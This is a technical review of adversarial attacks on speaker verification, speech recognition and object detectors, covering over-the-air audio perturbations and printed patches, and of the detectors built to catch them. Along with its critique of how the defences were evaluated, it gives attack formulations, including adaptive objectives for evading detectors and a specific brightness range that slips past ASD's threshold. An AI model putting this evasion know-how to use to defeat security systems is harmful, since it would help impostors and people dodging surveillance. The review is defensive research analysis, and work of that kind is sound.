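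The attacks targeted four verification models: ECAPA, XVector, ResNet and RawNet. One attack ran PGD on a single model, and another ran it on three models together to see whether the result also fooled the fourth. For some models, both attacks were repeated with a replay simulator, a neural network trained to imitate a particular loudspeaker and phone. The simulator supplies the starting sound and is used to check after each step whether the attack would still work.

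AdvSV 2.0 is a dataset of 629,735 attack clips, lasting about 800 hours, made from the speech of 5,669 audiobook readers. Of these, 45,352 are unplayed files. The rest were played in a soundproof studio through three loudspeakers, priced at about 50, 90 and 300 US dollars, and recorded on three phones 30 centimetres away. The same attack usually appears once for each of the nine pairs of loudspeaker and phone, so the counts imply only about 65,000 different attack sounds.

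PGD attacks with white-box access to the verification model always succeeded when given to it as files. After playback they still fooled ECAPA, XVector and ResNet practically every time, but fooled RawNet only 33.5% of the time. Using the simulator raised RawNet's figure to 66.9%. RawNet works directly on the waveform, while the other three use a summary of the sound's frequencies that playback disturbs less. Attacks made on three of the models fooled the fourth 67% to 89% of the time as files, and 6 to 13 percentage points less often after playback. The tests were done in a silent studio at a distance of 30 centimetres, which favours the attacker, so the playback success rates would probably be lower in a living room.

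### A detector trained only on clean speech

The team's attack detector, CODA-OCC, learns what clean speech looks like and flags anything too different.

1. Run the clip through wav2vec 2.0, a speech model pre-trained on large amounts of audio, and take the activity of its inner layers.
2. Use a further network to turn this activity into a point z.
3. During training on clean speech, fit a sphere with centre c and radius R around the points by minimising R² + the average of max(0, ‖z − c‖² − R²). The first term shrinks the sphere, and the second penalises clean clips left outside it.
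4. Flag a new clip if its point lies outside the sphere.

CODA-OCC refines this basic method in two ways. It fits a separate sphere for each layer and keeps the spheres' centres apart, which preserves the different information in each layer. It also pulls together the spheres for clean speech from two sources, the Libri-Light audiobooks and the VoxCeleb2 YouTube recordings, which have more background noise.

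The table compares the basic method and CODA-OCC with an older detector, which rebuilds the clip with a speech synthesiser and checks whether the verification score changes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive rate equals the share of missed attacks, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Attack detector | Equal error rate | False positives, audiobooks | False positives, YouTube | Missed attacks |
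|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the clip | 19.8% | 5.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% |
| Basic one-class method | 37.4% | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| CODA-OCC | 11.2% | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% |

CODA-OCC is clearly the best of the three, but flagging one clean YouTube clip in five is too much for most uses.

CODA-OCC doesn't train on attacks, so in that sense every test attack is new to it. But the team chose the final version by its equal error rate on validation data. Calculating that rate requires attacks, so some attacks of the same kinds as those in the test probably influenced the choice. The paper doesn't give separate error rates for each attack, or for audio files and clips played through a loudspeaker.

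Without that breakdown, it isn't clear that CODA-OCC detects attack files at all. Files make up at most 8.3% of the attack clips in the test, so it could miss them all and still have a miss rate of 11.2%.

### Recognising playback instead of the attack

If a test plays the attack clips through a loudspeaker but not the clean ones, an attack detector can do well by recognising the sound of a loudspeaker in a room. Playing and re-recording the clean speech as well fixes this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did so in *AdvSV* for an earlier dataset, with the same kind of studio and devices but a different one-class detector. The table gives the detector's equal error rates.

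| What the detector had to tell apart | PGD on one model | PGD on three models |
|---|---|---|
| Attack files from unplayed clean speech | 66.73% | 69.83% |
| Played attacks from unplayed clean speech | 3.49% | 3.20% |
| Played attacks from played clean speech | 33.53% | 34.61% |

The same detector separated clean speech played through a loudspeaker from unplayed clean speech with an error of 6.66%, so its low error on played attacks mostly reflects how well it recognises playback. On attack files it did worse than chance, rating them as more normal than clean speech.

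The detector's error still depended on the equipment after it had trained on clean speech played through a loudspeaker. For the same PGD attacks on one model, the error was 2.3% with the medium-priced loudspeaker and one phone, and 65% with the cheapest loudspeaker and another phone.

CODA-OCC uses different features, so these figures don't prove that it has the same weakness. But its false positive rate is nearly eight times as high on YouTube speech as on audiobooks, so it is sensitive to recording conditions and would probably flag a lot of replayed clean speech too. The missing comparison is more surprising because the 2023 and 2025 studies share a first author.

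A bank that expects customers to speak live may want a playback detector that flags any speech from a loudspeaker, since it would also catch a plain recording of a customer's voice. But it would not help against an attacker who can submit an audio file, and it would raise false alarms wherever genuine speech arrives through a loudspeaker.

### Logit noising

Park, Ji and Kim (2021), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, played and re-recorded their clean speech as well as the attacks. Their detector protects DeepSpeech, which gives every letter a score, or logit, at each moment. In adversarial audio, the top-scoring letter tends to lead the others by less than it does in clean speech. The detector adds random noise to the logits, decodes them again and measures the character error rate between the two transcripts. It does this four times and flags the clip if the average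 error rate exceeds 60%. The method is fast because the neural network runs only once.

Logit noising made no errors on three attacks supplied as audio files, including Carlini and Wagner's. Park and colleagues then played two attacks in a small room and recorded them on a phone half a metre away. They used 500 attack clips and 500 clean ones for Yakura and Sakuma's attack, but had only 16 attack clips and 4 clean ones for Metamorph.

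| Attack detector | Yakura and Sakuma, missed | Yakura and Sakuma, false positives | Metamorph, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filters | 98.6% | 0% | 16 of 16 |
| Temporal dependency, first half | 58.8% | 5.4% | 11 of 16 |
| Added reverberation | 10.6% | 2.0% | 7 of 16 |
| Logit noising | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1 of 16 |

The random filters caught all of Carlini and Wagner's files but missed nearly all the attacks played through a loudspeaker. This is probably because a sound made to work in many rooms also still works after a defender filters it. An over-the-air attack can therefore get past detectors that alter the sound, even if the attacker doesn't know about them.

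The clean speech was played through the same loudspeaker, so the 0.6% false positive rate is good evidence that logit noising doesn't just detect playback. Replaying the clean speech also made it harder to distinguish from the attacks. At the noise level Park and colleagues chose, the estimated probability that noise would change the top-scoring letter was 0.40 to 0.45 for the attacks. The two values for clean speech were 0.02 and 0.24, and the higher one is presumably for the replayed recordings.

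Park and colleagues used other examples of Yakura and Sakuma's attack to set the noise level and threshold, so it doesn't count as an unseen attack. They don't report how many of the attacks still produced the target phrase when played through a loudspeaker.

They also left adaptive attacks to future work, predicting that making an adversarial example robust to the noise would take too much computation. That prediction looks optimistic, because an attacker mainly needs to raise the scores of the planted letters further above those of the alternatives, and the confidence setting in the CW attack on images already does something very similar. The added sound would probably have to be louder.

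### FraudWhistler

*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack detector for speaker recognition and tests it against adaptive attacks. The detector makes several altered copies of a recording by rounding its values more coarsely, compressing it, adding noise, adding echo, deleting short stretches of sound, and deleting bands of frequencies. It measures how much the speaker-recognition score changes for each copy. A one-class classifier trained on 700 clean recordings then classifies the pattern of changes as normal or abnormal.

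FraudWhistler's headline result is a robust accuracy of 98.7% against five static attacks. Robust accuracy counts an attack as handled if FraudWhistler flags it or if the attack fails to fool the system. In the verification test, FraudWhistler flagged 87.8% of all attack files and about 6% of clean ones. 83.4% of the attacks fooled the unprotected system, and 2.4% fooled it and escaped detection. FraudWhistler therefore caught about 97% of the successful attacks, which is a strong result for a static test.

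The team also played 3,000 attacks in a 6 by 7 metre room, varying the distance, the background noise and the recording device. Robust accuracy was at least 96% for every device and at least 97% at every distance. But attacks fail more often as the distance or the noise increases, and those failures raise the defence's robust accuracy. With 60 decibels of background noise, the system had a robust accuracy of at least 95% even without an attack detector.

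The paper doesn't report a false positive rate for clean speech replayed through a loudspeaker. A detector that flagged everything played through a loudspeaker would have a robust accuracy of 100% in this test, so the playback results don't rule out the confusion found in the AdvSV recordings.

#### The adaptive test

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) had already found that defences tested on only a few static attacks became ineffective against adaptive ones. The adaptive attack on FraudWhistler assumes full knowledge of the speaker-recognition system and the attack detector. It uses the objective

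minimise L(x + δ) + c₁ · L(d₁(x + δ)) + … + c₆ · L(d₆(x + δ)), with the peak of δ below ε,

where L falls as the system becomes more likely to accept the target speaker, and d₁ to d₆ are the six alterations. As the budget grew, the attack's success rate reached about 75%. By then the added sound had more than 3% of the speech's power.

The abstract gives an accuracy of 84% "in the worst case", but this figure depends on human listeners. The team asked 31 volunteers to pick out adversarial recordings. Louder perturbations are easier for people to notice and harder for FraudWhistler to detect, and at one perturbation budget the volunteers and FraudWhistler each identified 84% of the attacks. This is the worst case only if the attacker also has to get past a human listener. When a machine answers the phone, there may be no such listener, and the relevant figure is then the 25% of attacks that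 still fail at the larger budget.

The attack may also have been weaker than its objective suggests. The pseudo-code in the appendix alters the clean recording before adding the perturbation, using d(x) + δ instead of d(x + δ). This may be only a misprint, but if the experiment followed the pseudo-code, the perturbation was not optimized to survive the alterations.

### Adaptive attacks played aloud

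FraudWhistler's adaptive test appears to have used only audio files, and the studies of AdvSV, CODA-OCC and logit noising include no adaptive attack. No published study appears to have played aloud an attack designed to fool both the speech system and the detector.

The methods for such an attack already exist. If S is the detector's suspicion score, an attacker could

minimise the average over h of [ℓ(h ∗ (x + δ), t) + λ · S(h ∗ (x + δ))].

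Having to evade a detector as well would probably require a louder sound, and some attacks might no longer work when played through a loudspeaker. This conflict is smaller with FraudWhistler because its alterations include noise and echo, which an attack made for many rooms already has to withstand.

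## Printed patches and the attack detectors meant to find them

A printed patch is a pattern that an attacker prints and then wears or sticks to an object, and it has to fool the model after a camera has photographed it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences against patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. One of them, PAD, was among the three best on digital images but fell behind many others on photographs of printed patches because it mistook people for patches.

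### A visible change in one place

The image attacks described so far mostly change every pixel slightly. A patch attack changes one area, such as a square on a person's chest. If p is the patch, the altered image is

x′ = m · A(p) + (1 − m) · x,

where the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and A scales, turns and places the patch. The attacker has to limit the patch's area, but not its strength.

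Most of the attacks in this section target object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing they recognise. A hiding attack makes the object detector miss the person carrying the patch, while an appearing attack makes it report something that isn't there. *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), which introduces a defence called NutNet, criticises most earlier defences for working only against hiding attacks.

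Attackers usually make one patch for many images and prepare it for the camera in advance. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, train a hiding patch to

minimise the average over images and transformations of (highest score for any object) + 2.5 · (total variation of p).

The transformations are random changes in rotation, size, brightness, contrast and noise, and they serve the same purpose as averaging over many rooms in an audio attack. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth patterns, which printers and cameras reproduce better. Many attackers also penalise colours that a printer can't produce. Bagley and colleagues build the patch from blocks that are each a single colour, because a distant camera mixes neighbouring colours and loses fine detail.

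Patches break several assumptions behind detectors built for faint changes. Layer Regression relies on an attack barely altering the classifier's early layers, although it still did well on patches added digitally to traffic signs. Feature squeezing relies on smoothing and rounding to remove the perturbation, but large blocks of strong colour survive both. But a patch covers only one area of the image, so a defender can look for it and cover it up.

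### Finding the patch and covering it

Most of the defences Zheng and colleagues tested find the suspicious area of an image, blacken or blur it, and run the object detector on the result. They are meant to restore the right answer, but any of them could also detect attacks by raising an alarm whenever it finds a patch.

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to recognise patches, especially natural-looking ones such as a picture of a dog. SAC trains a network to outline patches. Both depend on the patches used in training. LGS and Jedi use fixed rules instead. LGS looks for abrupt changes between pixels, and Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, meaning dense and unpredictable detail. NutNet and DIFFender use generative models to find areas that don't look like part of a clean image.

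PAD needs no training on patches. It uses two properties that Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) expect every patch to have: content unrelated to its surroundings and image quality that differs from theirs.

1. Slide a window over the image and measure the mutual information between each window and its neighbours, which is how much one reveals about the other.
2. Compress the image again at several quality settings and measure how much each pixel changes. Areas that were originally compressed differently react differently.
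3. Stretch both maps to the same range and average them.
4. Keep the highest fifth of the values and remove small isolated spots.
5. Divide the image into objects and regions with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a ready-made segmentation network. Blacken every region that lies mostly inside the remaining area.

Step 4 sets a new threshold for each image, so a fifth of the pixels pass it whether or not the image contains a patch. PAD relies on the later clean-up and the match with SAM's regions to avoid altering clean images.

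### Average precision

The usual score for these defences is average precision (AP), a measure from object detection. A predicted box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which raises recall, the share of real objects found, but usually lowers precision, the share of boxes that are correct. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

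Suppose a photograph contains two people, and the object detector draws three boxes. In order of confidence, they surround the first person, a lamp post and the second person. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 2/3 from there to a recall of 1, so average precision (AP) is about 0.83. If a patch completely hides the second person from the detector, recall never exceeds 0.5, and AP falls to 0.5.

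AP for people measures how well the object detector works after the defence has acted, but not the defence's detection rate or false positive rate. If a defence blackens a poster behind two people in a clean photograph, that is a false alarm, but AP stays the same as long as the object detector still finds both people. One object detector's AP on clean images was 96.11% with PAD and 96.13% without it. This shows that PAD rarely hid people in those images, but not how often it blackened something else. A defence can also miss a patch without lowering AP, if the patch didn't fool the object detector anyway.

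Some papers instead compute AP for the patches, treating each patch as an object to find. This is closer to a detection rate, but it still averages over thresholds. If every test image contains a patch, there are also no clean images on which to count false alarms.

### Eleven defences on 94,000 images

Zheng and colleagues used 13 attacks and 11 object detectors to make 94 patches. They created 94,000 images by adding the patches to photographs from the public datasets INRIA-Person and MS COCO. APRICOT, an earlier collection of photographed patches, has 1,011 images.

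The main comparison uses hiding attacks. The table gives the AP for people, averaged over attacks and object detectors, and the lowest AP for any pairing of an attack with an object detector.

| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | not given |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Adyolo | 63.1% | 26.6% |
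| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The three leaders' average scores are within one point of one another, but their worst-case scores differ by up to 15 points. The worst case matters more against an attacker who can choose the patch. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live video, while NutNet takes 71 milliseconds. DIFFender may have scored low partly because Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild it from incomplete code for the re-test.

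The other two of the eleven, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified defences, with proofs that hold for patches of limited size and number. With one patch per image and the object detector YOLOv3, they reached an AP of about 69%, while NutNet and PAD reached about 87%. These scores come from only one attack, however, whereas the proofs also cover attacks that nobody has tried.

Zheng and colleagues call their setting a worst case because the attacker has white-box access to the object detector. The attacks ignore the defences, however, so this is a static test of the defences and a worst case only for the object detector.

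#### Natural-looking patches

The defences gained little against natural-looking patches. NutNet raised AP by 31 points against T-SEA, whose patch has an abstract pattern, but by only 7 points against GNAP, which makes natural-looking patches. Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches evade defences better. But GNAP is also a much weaker attack, so there was less AP to recover. Before any defence, AP was 73.5% under GNAP and 36.6% under T-SEA. After NutNet, it was still higher under GNAP.

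The overlap between the area a defence marks and the true patch is better evidence. For T-SEA patches, the area shared by NAPGuard's marking and the true patch was 77% of the total area the two covered. For GNAP patches it was 11%, although NAPGuard was designed for natural-looking patches and Wu and colleagues reported an average improvement of 60.24% in patch AP on them. *DynamicPAE* (2024) also found NAPGuard weaker on natural-looking patches, with a patch AP of 0.66 on one kind, compared with 0.95 on the paper's own most aggressive patches. Milder settings made the paper's own patches harder to detect but less effective.

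Zheng and colleagues found that abstract patches resemble one another statistically, while natural-looking patches are further from the rest. A defence trained on abstract patches would therefore face an unseen attack when it encountered a natural-looking one. Many researchers had attributed the difficulty of detecting natural-looking patches to fine detail, which supposedly blends into the surroundings, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between the two kinds.

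Retraining three defences on the new dataset raised their AP by 15.09 points on average, with the 21 individual gains ranging from 3 to 67 points. The largest gain was for SAC, whose AP rose from 4% to 71% on an attack left out of the retraining. Adyolo gained only 4 points on the same attack, so more varied training can help with unseen patches, but not reliably.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Covering part of a patch can be enough to disable it, while a mask that also covers part of the person can hide that person from the object detector.

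### Adaptive attacks on patch defences

Zheng and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks against the defences, and report that these can substantially bypass them. SAC was easy to evade. LGS looks for abrupt changes between pixels, so a smoother patch could evade it. PAD was largely unaffected. They attribute this to SAM's complexity, which makes useful gradients hard to compute, and attribute DIFFender's relative resistance to the randomness of its generative model.

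Both explanations depend on the attacker's search being hard, and a better search can remove that kind of protection, as it did for one of WaveGuard's transformations. An attacker might not even need gradients through SAM. PAD blackens a region only if most of it lies in the highest fifth of the combined map, so a patch with low values in that map would escape regardless of SAM's output.

The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is stronger because it concerns the patch itself. Jedi looks for dense detail and Zmask for abnormally strong activity inside the network, and removing either also weakens the attack. But this may hold only for some attacks, since in a separate adaptive test, described below, Jedi kept an AP of 64% against a square patch but less than 3% against patterned clothing.

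### The test with printed patches

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues took 540 frames of 30 kinds of printed patch with an iPhone 16 Pro. They varied the distance (3, 6 and 9 metres), the light (five levels) and the viewing angle (−90° to 90°). The average of 18 frames per patch is too few to cover several angles at every combination of distance and light.

The attacks weakened in brighter light and with distance, with AP rising from about 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 metres. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30° of straight on, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Part of this pattern arises because a patch seen from the side often fails by itself, so the defence scores well without having found it, much as FraudWhistler benefited when played sounds failed at a distance.

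Defences that did well on digital images generally did well here too, except for PAD. It still found the patches, but its masks often covered people as well, and an object detector can't recognise a person under a black shape.

PAD's design may explain why this matters more in photographs of printed patches. In a digital test, the attacker pastes a patch into a finished photograph, so the patch has a different compression history and step 2 can pick it out. A camera captures a printed patch together with the rest of the scene, so much of that difference disappears. Jing and colleagues expected this and suggested changing the weights for physical attacks. But with the standard settings, the weakened signal still makes up half of the combined map, and a fifth of the pixels still pass the threshold. Those pixels could easily include a person who stands out from the background.

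PAD had done well in its own paper's physical tests. On APRICOT, whose patches make an object detector report things that aren't there, PAD cut the attack success rate to 2.27%. But that rate counts only the false objects, so blacking out a person by mistake doesn't affect it. Jing and colleagues also filmed nine printed patches and chose 1,100 frames in which the attacks worked relatively well, which makes the test harder for a defence. PAD still beat SAC and Jedi, but these were the only two competitors, and neither is among the leaders in the later digital comparison.

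*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a study of attacks on driving systems, reports a similar error, in which PAD covered buildings behind pedestrians. It also found that NAPGuard's patch AP fell from 99.5% on INRIA-Person to 43–58% on four high-resolution datasets, where NAPGuard drew its boxes too small or missed the patch. The paper says both defences do well on INRIA-Person because they were trained on it, but that explanation can't be true of PAD.

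### Adaptive attacks and filmed clothing

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average precision (AP) of 100% on filmed attacks and much lower figures on digital ones. Its defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), looks for areas with unusually strong contrast at several scales. At the finest scale, it computes the horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences within each block of four pixels. It repeats this on the block averages to cover larger patterns, then blurs any area where the combined differences exceed a threshold.

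With brightness measured from 0 to 1, the threshold at the finest scale is 0.17. A block of vertical stripes with values of 0.9 and 0.1 has a difference of (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.8, so ASD blurs it. An attacker who knows the threshold can restrict the patch to values between 0.415 and 0.585. The strongest stripes then have a difference of exactly 0.17, so ASD doesn't blur them.

Zhang and colleagues tested ASD against this restricted attack and two others, one that computes gradients through the whole system and one that adds a penalty for contrast. Against a square patch, ASD kept an AP of about 72% under the other two attacks but 58.8% under the restricted one. They therefore combined ASD with an object detector adversarially trained on faint changes, and the lowest AP under any of the three attacks was then 88.0%.

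When the same patch was made without regard to the defence, AP was 83.8% with ASD alone and 93.2% with the combination. Knowledge of the defence therefore lowered AP by a further 25 points for ASD and about 5 for the combination.

The tests on clothing gave a much larger gap. AdvTexture covers a whole garment with an adversarial pattern, and AdvCaT does the same with camouflage colours. The digital tests used rendered people and attacks designed for each defence, whereas the physical test used clothes designed to fool an undefended object detector. For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues took 192 frames per attack from six videos, with three actors in each of two scenes. The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN, the object detector under attack.

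| Defence | AdvTexture, digital adaptive | AdvTexture, filmed static | AdvCaT, digital adaptive | AdvCaT, filmed static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| ASD | 15.9% | 85.9% | 4.7% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial training | 29.1% | 99.0% | 39.6% | 100% |
| Both | 70.1% | 100% | 54.6% | 100% |

The top row of the table shows that Zhang and colleagues' clothes hid people from the undefended object detector almost as well on film as in digital images. For these clothes, that result doesn't support their argument that digital attacks are harder to defend against because printing, light and distance weaken physical ones. The physical test was easier because the clothes targeted a different model from the one under test. Adversarial training alone reached 99% and 100%, so the test hardly measures what ASD adds.

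The attacks being compared differ in both what the attacker knows and how the attack is delivered. Testing a filmed garment designed against the full defence would separate the effects of the two. The 100% figure also comes from only six videos per attack, and neighbouring frames in a video are much alike.

Some other defences did poorly even on this static test. NAPGuard's AP was 13% on AdvTexture and 5% on AdvCaT, probably because it looks for separate patches and not for patterns over a whole garment. LGS scored 0.4% on one and 98.8% on the other. In the digital tests, a JPEG-compression method designed for faint noise reduced AP against the square patch to 31%, from 37% with no defence.

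Zhang and colleagues aren't worried if ASD blurs the print on an ordinary T-shirt, because the object detector can still find the wearer. That is reasonable for a defence that repairs images, but if ASD were used as an attack detector, every shirt it blurred could set off a false alarm.

### How a patch's success depends on the scene

A patch pasted into a digital image always looks flat and sharp, even if the real one would be nearly edge-on to the camera. To measure how much this matters, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, fixed printed patches to seven objects, including road signs and a laptop, and photographed each object from about 305 positions. The patches were meant to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. The table gives the success rate in the photographs.

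| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not given |

In close views from a steep angle, digitally pasted patches succeeded 59.9% of the time, while real ones almost never did. Beyond three metres, however, pasted patches succeeded less often than real ones. The 66.9% at a steep angle in the middle row suggests that no simple rule about angle holds, though that group may contain different objects from the others.

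Yuan and Zhang propose building a 3D model of the scene from photographs, attaching the patch to the object in the model and rendering it from any position. The attack's overall success rate was 45.96% in the renderings and 45.26% in the photographs, which they report as 99.30% consistency. Errors partly cancel in these overall rates, and beyond three metres the renderings overestimated success by 15 to 17 points.

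AdvScene contains about 2,450 rendered views of each of 59 everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. Patches worked best near the view they were optimised for and weakened as the camera moved away. Patches trained without random transformations had almost no effect from other views. Varying shape and position during training helped, while blur or camera noise alone barely did. In the driving scenes, success was asymmetric across viewing angles because a car passes a sign on one side, and the range of views where patches worked differed between two object detectors. AdvScene didn't include attack detectors, so its results don't show when a defence can find the patches.

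### Unseen patches and natural noise

*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tests detectors that decide whether an image contains a patch. Kumar and Agarwal added ten patches to photographs from ImageNet and COCO, and trained simple classifiers on features from ready-made vision networks. When they trained and tested on the same patch, the best combination of network and classifier was right about 99% of the time on both datasets. They warn that such figures "can provide a false sense of security".

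They then trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. The best combination was 79.9% accurate on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet, and a different combination had done best on familiar patches. Accuracy on COCO ranged from 73% to 86% depending on the training patch. Random noise in the test images lowered accuracy by another five or six points. These figures cover clean and patched images together, so they don't show how many of the errors were false alarms.

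Noise also made the patches more effective. With Gaussian noise, the attack success rate rose from 46% to 78% on the classifier ResNet-18, but only from 0.7% to 4.1% on a vision transformer. Object detectors also performed worse, but the paper has no results for noise without a patch, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the noise alone. Kumar and Agarwal added both the patches and the noise digitally, and a noisy camera may behave differently.

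### Whether the camera helps the defender

Patches often fail in real conditions. Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard people, at distances from 2 to 9 metres. Their effect tended to fade with distance, though with large unexplained jumps. In a trial with real people, the patches failed under most changes of position and rotation. Physical tests on object detectors the patches hadn't been made for gave results too poor to report.

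How much this helps depends on the attacker's aim. Someone hiding from a security camera has to succeed in nearly every frame, because one clear detection can give them away. An attacker who wants a car to misread a sign may need to succeed only over a few metres of road. Attackers can also design for changing views, as the filmed clothing shows.

A weaker attack doesn't make the attack detector better, either. Distance and noise also affect the evidence the attack detector needs, as the falls in NAPGuard's score and in Kumar and Agarwal's accuracies suggest. The results give much stronger support to the claim that many patches fail in practice than to the claim that defences can reliably find the patches that work.

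The physical tests of defences are also small, and none used a patch designed to evade the defence. Printing might make such a patch harder to use. For example, the pattern that evades ASD uses only 17% of the brightness range, so poor light or a cheap printer could wash it out. That would help the defender, but confirming it would require printing and filming the pattern.

Bagley and colleagues' set-up would suit this test. The screen can show many patches, including adaptive ones, in exactly the same position. Showing harmless patterns on the same screen would give a false positive rate and reveal whether an attack detector responded only to the screen's glow.
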